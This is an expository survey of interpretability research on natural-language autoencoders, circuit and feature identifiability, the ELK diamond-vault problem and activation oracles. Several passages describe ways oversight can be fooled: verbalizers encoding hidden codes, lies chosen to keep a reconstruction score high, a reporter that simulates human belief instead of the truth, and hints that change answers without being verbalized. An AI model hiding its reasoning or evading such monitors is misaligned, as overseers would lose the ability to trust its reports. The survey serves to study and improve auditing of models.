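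Released NLAs show less sign of such codes. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase texts from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA and measured how far the reconstruction moved, as a fraction of its distance to the reconstruction from another activation's text. The median was 0.02, but in 5 per cent of cases it moved more than 0.25, and nobody could tell which cases these would be by reading the paraphrases. Denamganaï also cites a test by Audrey Anurin in which one model's reconstructor used texts written by another model's verbalizer. The drop in performance was equivalent to losing 20 to 60 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Codes may therefore contribute to these scores, but a good part of the scores comes from ordinary summaries of the input.

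### Choosing the true account from a line-up

A text with many false claims might still help an auditor choose between a true account and a false one. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just under 100 real conversations between people and chatbots for each model.

For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then made up to eight false versions of the account, each with one or two claims changed. For example, if the true account is that the user wants help with a Python function, a false version might say a JavaScript function. A false version was kept only if the words introduced by the edit did not appear in the conversation and a model reading the conversation chose the true account whichever of the two came first. Testing both orders was necessary because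 the model tended to pick the first account. When both accounts were true, it chose the same one in both orders only 28 per cent of the time.

Another language model then read the NLA's text about an activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that the text supported. Its score is the share of rival accounts ranked below the true one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

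Scores above 0.5 don't show that the NLA's text helped, because an edited account may sound less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the NLA's text from a different conversation. The score from this control is the shuffled-evidence floor f. If s is the score with the right text, the gain is

(s − f) / (1 − f)

which has the same form as the calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues. For Qwen2.5-7B, s was 0.615 and f was 0.563. The text therefore closed 0.052 of the remaining 0.437, a gain of 12 per cent. Without the control, 0.615 would have looked like a much larger effect.

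The next table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent. In the first column of results, the rivals are true accounts of other conversations, so the task is only to identify the right conversation. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account while the rivals stay the same.

| What does the choosing | Right conversation | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
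| Language model reading the conversation | 95 | 99.7 | 92 |
| Language model reading the NLA's text | 73 | 12 | 12.5 |
| The NLA's own reconstructor | 58 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma's reconstructor | 64 | 18 | 7 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 74 | 17 | 5 |

The two reconstructors turn the NLA's text and each account into activations, then select the account whose activation is most similar to the text's. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the conversation's content from the activation.

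The NLA's texts were good enough to identify the conversation but not exactly what happened in it. For Gemma, the language model reading the NLA's texts gained about 25 per cent against close rivals. This was twice the gain for Qwen but still far less than that of a model that read the conversation itself. When Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the NLA's text and the true account, the language model almost always chose correctly, so its low scores are not due to overlooking details in the text.

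The reconstructors' apparent success against close rivals disappeared when the true account was reworded, so they had mostly been responding to wording. A private code is unlikely to explain Qwen's poor results, since Gemma's reconstructor did as well with Qwen's texts as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On the original wording of Gemma's texts, however, Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's, so the Gemma pair may share some conventions that other reconstructors cannot use.

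The comparison with the full conversation puts the NLA at a disadvantage because the NLA is given only a single activation, and the probe's results suggest that many of the relevant details may not be easy to read from it. For example, an activation taken hundreds of words into a conversation may retain little trace of the question about Python that started it. The test therefore measures what an auditor can learn from one NLA text, but does not show how much information the verbalizer lost and how much was already missing from the activation. An auditor also does not need an NLA to settle facts that are plain in the conversation. Denamganaï uses these facts because the right answers are known, and argues that failure on these easy cases gives no reason to trust the texts on harder ones.

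For broad properties, NLA texts can be more useful. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's first language. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it guessed better from NLA texts about its own activations than from the document. The texts contained information that the model used but could not report well when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did even better from the documents alone.

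### Did a hint cause the answer?

NLAs would be most useful for learning facts that cannot be determined from the conversation, such as why a model gave a particular answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered with a single letter.

In one example the correct answer was A, but Qwen2.5-7B chose B when given no hint. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured D, the model switched to D, so the hint caused the answer. When the prompt said the professor favoured B, the model still chose B, so the hint didn't change the answer. In both cases, the prompt contains a hint naming a letter and the model answers with that letter. Telling the cases apart requires the run without a hint, which whoever has to choose between the two explanations doesn't see.

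However, a hint that changes the answer here always points to a wrong option, while the model's own answer is usually right. So someone who knows the correct answers could guess that the hint was the cause whenever the hint is wrong. This shortcut would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without any knowledge of the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option, because the shortcut does no better than chance on them.

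A linear probe could find the information in the activation just before the answer. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a case where the hint was the cause above one where it wasn't. On the two question sets, the AUC was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. For Qwen, it was 0.84 on the cases from the first set where the model's own answer was also wrong. These values may be slightly too high, because Denamganaï chose the position where the probe did best out of nine compared on the same Qwen prompts.

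The texts included hardly any of this. None of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at this position mentioned a hint, and no method that relied on the texts gained more than about 8 per cent. Texts for the end of the hint did describe the hint, but they did so whether or not it later changed the answer.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled with the right answer, while the verbalizer received no indication that the test would be about hints. Even so, an auditor reading these texts might have concluded that the hint played no role.

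Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their prompts contained 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question wrongly, they tested whether NLA texts revealed if the mark had caused the error. The results stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and from earlier positions didn't help. One reason they consider is that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against this as a general explanation, although the models and prompts were different.

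### Attempts to repair the test

A reward meant to improve the verbalizer's claims can easily reward the wrong thing. Dingeto tried rewarding texts whose parts the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, while the share of individual claims that mattered to the reconstruction stayed the same. Generating five texts and having a judge pick the most truthful lowered the share of false claims only from 75 to 69 per cent, because the five rarely included a truthful one.

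Dingeto also tried changing the target model so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. The two agreed more closely because the activations began to lose the information that the text had failed to convey, and newly trained probes could no longer find that information.

The method that worked in Dingeto's experiments, called RECAP, also changes the target model, but it uses facts from outside the NLA. During training, small linear predictors read an activation and try to recover chosen facts about the input, such as which words occurred recently. The model's training loss becomes

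loss = ordinary prediction loss + w × loss of the predictors

where w sets how much the predictors count. This pushes the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto then measures success with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors have adapted to each other.

In the template stories, new NLAs for models trained this way produced text that gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. Dingeto next trained Pythia-160M, a small real language model, to keep track of 64 common words. Its prediction loss rose by about 0.01 nats, too small an increase to distinguish from zero. The table compares this model with one that had the same training without the predictors. The AUC is the chance that a probe on the activation ranks a true claim above a false one.

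| | Without the predictors | With the predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the NLA's text that were true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| AUC for the NLA's claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| AUC for lies chosen to keep the score high | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| AUC for random lies about words not on the list | 0.70 | 0.66 |

In the third row, a simulated editor tries to deceive an auditor by replacing a true word in the NLA's text with the false word that lowers the reconstruction score least. This lowered the score by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for a random false word. An auditor who trusted the score would have missed most of these false words, but the probe on the RECAP model still detected them.

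The text remained unreliable, since fewer than half of the words stated in it were true even with RECAP. Dingeto therefore recommends treating the NLA's text as a list of proposals and using the probe to decide which to accept. This checks the claims but gives up much of the appeal of NLAs. An auditor reads free English hoping to learn something nobody thought to ask about, whereas the probe can test only facts that someone chose before training, as the last row of the table shows.

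Developers also have to train a finished model further to apply RECAP to it. Most of the improvement disappeared after 250 steps of later training without the predictors, but using them in every tenth step preserved most of it. The model also may not use a fact that can be read from its activations. When Dingeto replaced the activations, behaviour barely changed, so RECAP can confirm what an activation contains but not why the model acted as it did.

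Denamganaï proposes changing the NLA's training instead, by adding a reward for texts that distinguish true accounts from similar false ones. Nobody has yet reported results for this. The training would need many accounts whose truth is already known. These are easy to write for the content of a conversation but hard to obtain for a model's plans or intentions, a problem researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

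## Small networks that fit several incompatible explanations

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model's activations, so it is hard to know how many alternatives a good one has. For a network with a handful of neurons, a computer can search through the possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues, who applied identifiability to neural networks, used networks this small to count how many explanations pass the field's usual tests.

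The main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its behaviour is completely known, but it is unclear which intermediate steps it takes and which neurons carry them out, since there are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT.

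### Counting the explanations that pass

Some researchers start by finding where in the network the computation happens. They look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the same output as the whole network when they remove everything else. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ, and it should be zero. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. The gates must be consistent, meaning that each neuron's gate, applied to the 0s and 1s of the neurons before it, gives that neuron's own 0 or 1.

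Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry its intermediate values. For example, a formula might compute u ("at least one input is 1") and v ("the inputs are not both 1"), and output 1 if u and v are both 1. To test whether a neuron carries u, a researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0, where u is 0, and records the neuron's activation. The researcher then runs the network on 0 and 1, where u and v are both 1, but replaces the neuron's activation with the recorded one. Changing u to 0 in the formula changes its output from 1 to 0, so if the neuron carries u, the network's output should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of inputs for which the network and the formula agree after this swap.

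Méloux and colleagues searched one XOR network for circuits and found 85 with zero error. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also tried the reverse approach on the same network, starting with only two formulas and looking for where the network might compute them. Both formulas reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

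A second XOR network, for which the paper lists some interpretations in full, shows where such numbers come from. One neuron in its first layer is most active when both inputs are 0 and least active when both are 1, so the cut-off can go in two places.

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | highest | 1 | 1 |
| one 0, one 1 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |

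The neuron means "not both" with the lower cut-off and "neither" with the higher one. One circuit that contains this neuron has 24 consistent interpretations, half of which use each meaning. The method allows each neuron only two values, so it cannot return another obvious interpretation, that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1.

Some of the explanations differ only in minor ways, so the totals overstate how many really different ones there are. Two of the 24 interpretations disagree only about what the output would be if both neurons in the second layer were 0, which no input produces. Two of the algorithms that fit this network are the same formula written differently, with a neuron standing for "both" in one and "not both" in the other.

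The number of explanations also grows quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the medians were 38 interpretations of circuits and 8 placements of algorithms. With five, they were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

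Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects this problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. Language models might still not have the problem, since they are far larger and do much harder tasks.

### Two copies of the same signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is A OR B. Either copy is enough to make Y equal to X. In real networks too, switching off one component sometimes changes nothing because another compensates.

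The usual test of a circuit, called faithfulness, is to set everything outside the circuit to 0 and check that the output stays the same. A circuit with neither A nor B always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. Circuits containing A alone, B alone, or both pass with no errors.

If we choose the smallest circuit that passes, we rule out the circuit with both A and B, but A alone and B alone remain tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, which is a symmetry like those of the four seasons. A rule that treats the two components alike therefore can't choose between them, however strongly it favours simplicity.

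Intervening on one component at a time does settle the question. The next table gives the network's output and the output each explanation predicts. An explanation that leaves out a component predicts that changing that component has no effect.

| Intervention | Network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
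| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only "A and B" is right in every row, so preferring the smallest circuit had eliminated the best explanation. If the five tests count equally, A alone and B alone each have an average error of one fifth, however often X is 1.

Adding tests can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. A researcher with only the faithfulness test can report only that either path is sufficient.

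The example is easy because we know in advance where to intervene. In a large network, a back-up path may operate only for certain inputs, and finding interventions that reveal such a path is an open problem. IIA can settle this example because setting A to the value it has when X is 1 is an interchange intervention. IIA did not settle the XOR networks because it scores one explanation at a time, and several incompatible explanations can all get a perfect score.

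### Maps that can match anything

In the XOR networks, particular neurons encoded each intermediate value. Larger networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible map g to the whole activation h and look for the algorithm's values in separate parts of g(h). To intervene, they replace one part and apply g⁻¹ to get an activation the network can use. The map g is usually a rotation or reflection, as in the Procrustes problem, but the definition of a match does not require this.

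Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if g can be any reversible function, essentially any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with a perfect IIA. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts can
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output
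- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order

The map can then work roughly like a lookup table. Each input produces a different activation, so g can identify the inputs involved, and g⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm's steps are then in the map, so the match is no evidence that they are in the network.

Like the relabelling proof for NLAs, this shows only that such a match exists, not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models of several sizes, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct completion is "Juana". The algorithm being matched to the models first works out the order of the two names, then picks one. With a flexible non-linear map, it perfectly matched models with random,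 untrained weights. It also matched small trained models that cannot do the task, though less well.

These maps passed a held-out test on new sentences with familiar names, but their IIA was low when the sentences contained only new names. This is evidence that the maps had learned facts about particular names rather than a step the model performs.

In another task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to judge whether the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One proposed algorithm scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Further experiments suggested that even the non-linear map was too small to find the match.

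Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that the network stores each value in a linear part of its activation space. One result makes this assumption plausible. As a 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this result into a formal argument, and they cite evidence that some networks encode concepts non-linearly. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task. Word translation had a similar trade-off, where more flexible maps needed more known pairs.

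A comparison with random networks would expose matches like these. *The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It recommends repeating each analysis on networks with the same design but random weights, and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

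With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test to linear classifiers that read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Classifiers for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words themselves and survives random layers.

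### Features that depend on the random start

Another approach doesn't start with a proposed algorithm, but tries to learn the model's own concepts from its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and uses only a few of them for each activation. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give an estimate ĥ. Training lowers

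‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (a penalty for using many features)

although some designs instead fix the number of features allowed. Training begins with random values in the encoder and decoder. If a model had one true set of features and this method could find it, the starting values should not matter.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random initialization. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity. This pairing has a fast, exact solution because both dictionaries describe directions in the same space. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.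 The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features, and a larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

Features without a partner in the other dictionary can still be easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nominal partner responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had an average cosine of only 0.10. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a feature would appear in another dictionary. Overlap between dictionaries increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for an older design that penalises the total strength of the features than for one that fixes the number of active features.

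Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less pessimistic picture. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42 per cent, because the model was different and only the decoder directions had to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features did far more harm to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones, which respond less often. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to simple word fragments.

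Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. To see how this can happen, suppose one run finds the three axes of an ordinary three-dimensional space, and another finds

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

These directions are also at right angles to one another, so either set can describe every point in the space exactly. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none count as shared. The data may support a claim about the space as a whole but not a label for any one direction in it.

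More training data can make features more reproducible, even after it has almost stopped improving reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 25 million tokens. When paired features had only moderately similar directions, their descriptions could be quite different, as when a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

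### Analysts who make different choices

A good explanation also should not depend on who does the analysis. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If a provider bases this documentation on a circuit, a second analyst using the same tool should reach a compatible conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this with the small language model GPT-2 and the same kind of task as "Juana and Kristi".

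An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose how to search for it, what to replace the removed parts with, how to alter the prompts for comparison, how to score the result and how large the circuit may be. Mahale varied these choices, along with the wording and sample of prompts, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether its main components were in early, middle or late layers, and whether it used few or many of them.

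Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28 per cent) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. The scoring method was the most influential choice, but holding it constant reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent.

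Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes would disagree 38 per cent of the time, so the discovered circuits contain some information, but not enough for two analysts to rely on reaching the same answer.

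One could object that different circuits can carry out the same computation, as a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues found. Mahale replies that two circuits usually don't succeed on the same prompts. They agreed on about 60 per cent of prompts, only slightly more than expected from how often each circuit is right. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. A circuit that cannot do the task is hardly a rival explanation of how the model does it. The 73 per cent therefore measures how much the tool's output varies, and is probably higher than the disagreement among explanations a careful analyst would accept. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

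### Does there have to be one right translation?

In Quine's best-known example of radical translation, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also refer to undetached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts and its present stage.

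The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same". If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, the supposed word for "same" can mean "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers still fit that translation. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, yet contradict each other sentence by sentence. He also thought there was no further fact about which was right.

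Donald Davidson's reply relies on a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should prefer translations that make speakers mostly right about the world. This rules out translating "gavagai" as "fox", which would make the speaker wrong almost every time, but not as "undetached rabbit part", which makes the speaker right whenever "rabbit" does. Davidson accepted that some choice remains, and compared it to measuring the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Charity is also a risky assumption for someone auditing an AI model, who is often looking for cases where the model is wrong.

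Lewis added a constraint on meanings. He called properties more natural when they mark real similarities between things. "Green" is more natural than "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", even though both fit everything a speaker has said about grass so far. Other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it assigns more natural meanings. On this view, whole rabbits are arguably a better candidate meaning than undetached rabbit parts.

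Preferring natural translations works like preferring simple circuits and has the same limit, since it cannot decide between explanations that tie exactly, such as A and B. It is also unclear whose standard of naturalness applies to a machine. If Hewitt and colleagues are right that people and machines divide up the world differently, the translation that seems most natural to people may be wrong for the model.

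Quine's linguist could observe only behaviour, and Chalmers points out that the same is true of Davidson's interpreter. Lewis's interpreter can also look inside, as can someone studying a neural network. The two-pathway network shows how much this can help, because only interventions inside it reveal that both components matter. But the result on non-linear maps shows that even internal facts are not enough unless something limits how the interpreter may connect them to concepts.

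On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control what the system does, so it does not matter if several succeed. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* is also pragmatic about which questions to ask. It adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed kinds of explanation and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanations fit best.

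How well an explanation predicts and controls a model's behavior depends on which cases researchers test. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as expected if the edit had changed its representation of the tower's location. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower.

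In the two-pathway network, the explanation "A alone" predicts Y perfectly as long as nobody interferes with the network. If a developer believed it and switched off A to stop Y from following X, Y would not change, because B still carries the signal.

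## Readers trained on known answers, and tests with planted secrets

An NLA learns without labels. Researchers can instead use examples with known answers to train a model to read activations. These examples serve as dictionary entries, but people can only label the ones whose answers they can check.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment.

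### The diamond in the vault

The core of the system is a predictor that takes a planned sequence of actions and the camera footage so far, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect.

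To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its internal state. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads this state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, if the predictor has variables that record what is at each point in the vault, the direct translator searches them for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

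| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

People can reliably label only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both have the same training loss. Now suppose people mislabel 10 of 1,000 videos because something in them is misleading. The human simulator makes the same mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990, so training favors the human simulator.

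### Proposals for separating the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for a conceivable case in which it would still produce a human simulator. They begin with better labels, which could come from a person who planned the trick in a video and so knows about tampering that other viewers miss. But a reporter could also match these labels by simulating an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human might invent. That reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

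AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may still know more than they do if training it produces knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. People could also adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might have no concept of a diamond or a thief, and then they couldn't use it to label the videos.

Other proposals keep the labels and penalise some property of the human simulator:

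- **Complexity.** The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. But if the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, those rules could become more complicated than the model of a human.
- **Computing time.** The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But this may not save enough time if human reasoning about the training videos is fairly easy to simulate.
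- **Reading late results.** The human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a thief first fixes the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. It is then settled that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is settled whether it is, so a reporter that answers early may give the human belief.
- **Inconsistency.** If two nearly identical situations both involve tampering, but people can see it in only one, a human simulator will report it only there. Comparing its answers could expose this. But a reporter could learn to be consistent in whatever ways people can check.

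The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for further ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward the reporter if a second model could guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. ARC objected that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing or in its answers to questions that people cannot settle. NLAs now use much the same reward, and Dingeto's small NLAs developed codes of this kind.

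Another idea was to train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. Each reporter would need only a small change from the one before. ARC replied that a predictor may at some point start representing the world in an entirely new way, and simulating a human might then be easier than learning to translate the new representation.

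These objections show only that no proposal is guaranteed to work, not that ordinary training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they wanted a method that would still work for systems far more capable than people. They also thought it plausible that the most natural way for a model to answer would be to translate its own state. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

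### How activation oracles and concept decoders learn

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by further training copies of the models they wanted to read. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. If v is an activation from the target model and h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in an early layer, the oracle continues from

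h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This adds the direction of v at the same length as h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a similar scale.

The training set has about a million examples, drawn from three sources:

1. Conversations in which a system prompt gives the target model a role or a rule, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle answers questions about the model's behaviour, and the system prompt supplies the right answers.
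2. Seven existing datasets of labelled texts, turned into yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive.
3. Ordinary text. The oracle receives activations from between one and twenty consecutive tokens and predicts up to twenty tokens that come before or after them. This needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answer.

In all three, the answer depends on text the model read or on the text around it. As with the two reporters, an oracle can score well either by reading how the model interpreted a text or by recovering the text and answering as any person reading it would.

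In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) limit the information that passes from the activations to the answer. An encoder measures each activation against 32,768 learned directions, which serve as concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest. A decoder, another language model, receives those concepts and the question but not the activation. The encoder does not receive the question, so it cannot adapt its list of concepts to what the questioner seems to want.

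The encoder and decoder first learn together from web text. The target model reads 32 tokens, the encoder processes its activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They label each conversation from the target model's behaviour. The target model answers several questions after the conversation, and the researchers keep the conversation only if all the answers fit the same assumption. The labels therefore don't rely on what a person can see in the text, but they would be wrong for a model that consistently hid an assumption.

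The decoder learned from 78 kinds of assumption and also worked on two it had not seen, gender and age. With enough training, it did about as well as a decoder that could read the full activations. Someone using the decoder can also look up the concepts behind an answer. When the target model refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety, while the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, which makes liability a reasonable hypothesis, though an active concept need not have caused the refusal. The concepts can also be odd proxies, such as the names Jeff and Luis in one example about a male user.

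### Changing the question changes the answer

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studied a model that had to recommend walking or driving. The researchers first tested whether an oracle could report the recommendation from activations covering the words in which the model had just stated it. They gave the oracle the same activations each time and changed only the question.

| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
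|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

An auditor who asked only the first question might have concluded that the answer was not in the activations. The paper therefore recommends testing each wording on a case where the answer is known to be there. The third question helps partly because it names the options, and guessing randomly between two options would get about eight right.

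Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, starting from their NLA verbalizers, and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles confidently invented details. Asked about a reply on electronic locks, one answered that people choose the code "C4YOURSELF" because it is easy to remember. The researchers find such errors harder to spot than an NLA's, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

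The order of the options can matter too, as in Denamganaï's line-ups. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the two options reversed, and averages the results. Averaging cancels any preference the oracle has for whichever option comes last, but not a general preference for one of the words.

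### Rebuilding the text instead of reading the state

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) makes the strongest criticism of the released oracles. Because most of the training consists of predicting nearby tokens, an oracle may recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it, which the paper calls text inversion. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle replies that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the reply may add nothing to what the text already shows.

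*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tasks designed so that the nearby text could not help the oracle. In one, a model received a problem about a swimming pool that was either complete or lacked the pool's length and width. The researchers found neutral phrases that occurred in the model's reasoning in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases alone, so the tokens were the same but the model's situation was different. In 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same classification for both versions, and it never identified what was missing.

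The oracle did little better on two other tasks. In the first, it was asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, and it repeatedly answered 10 or 12, even when the true answer was −8369. In the second, a hint about the user's preference had changed the model's answer, and the model justified the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

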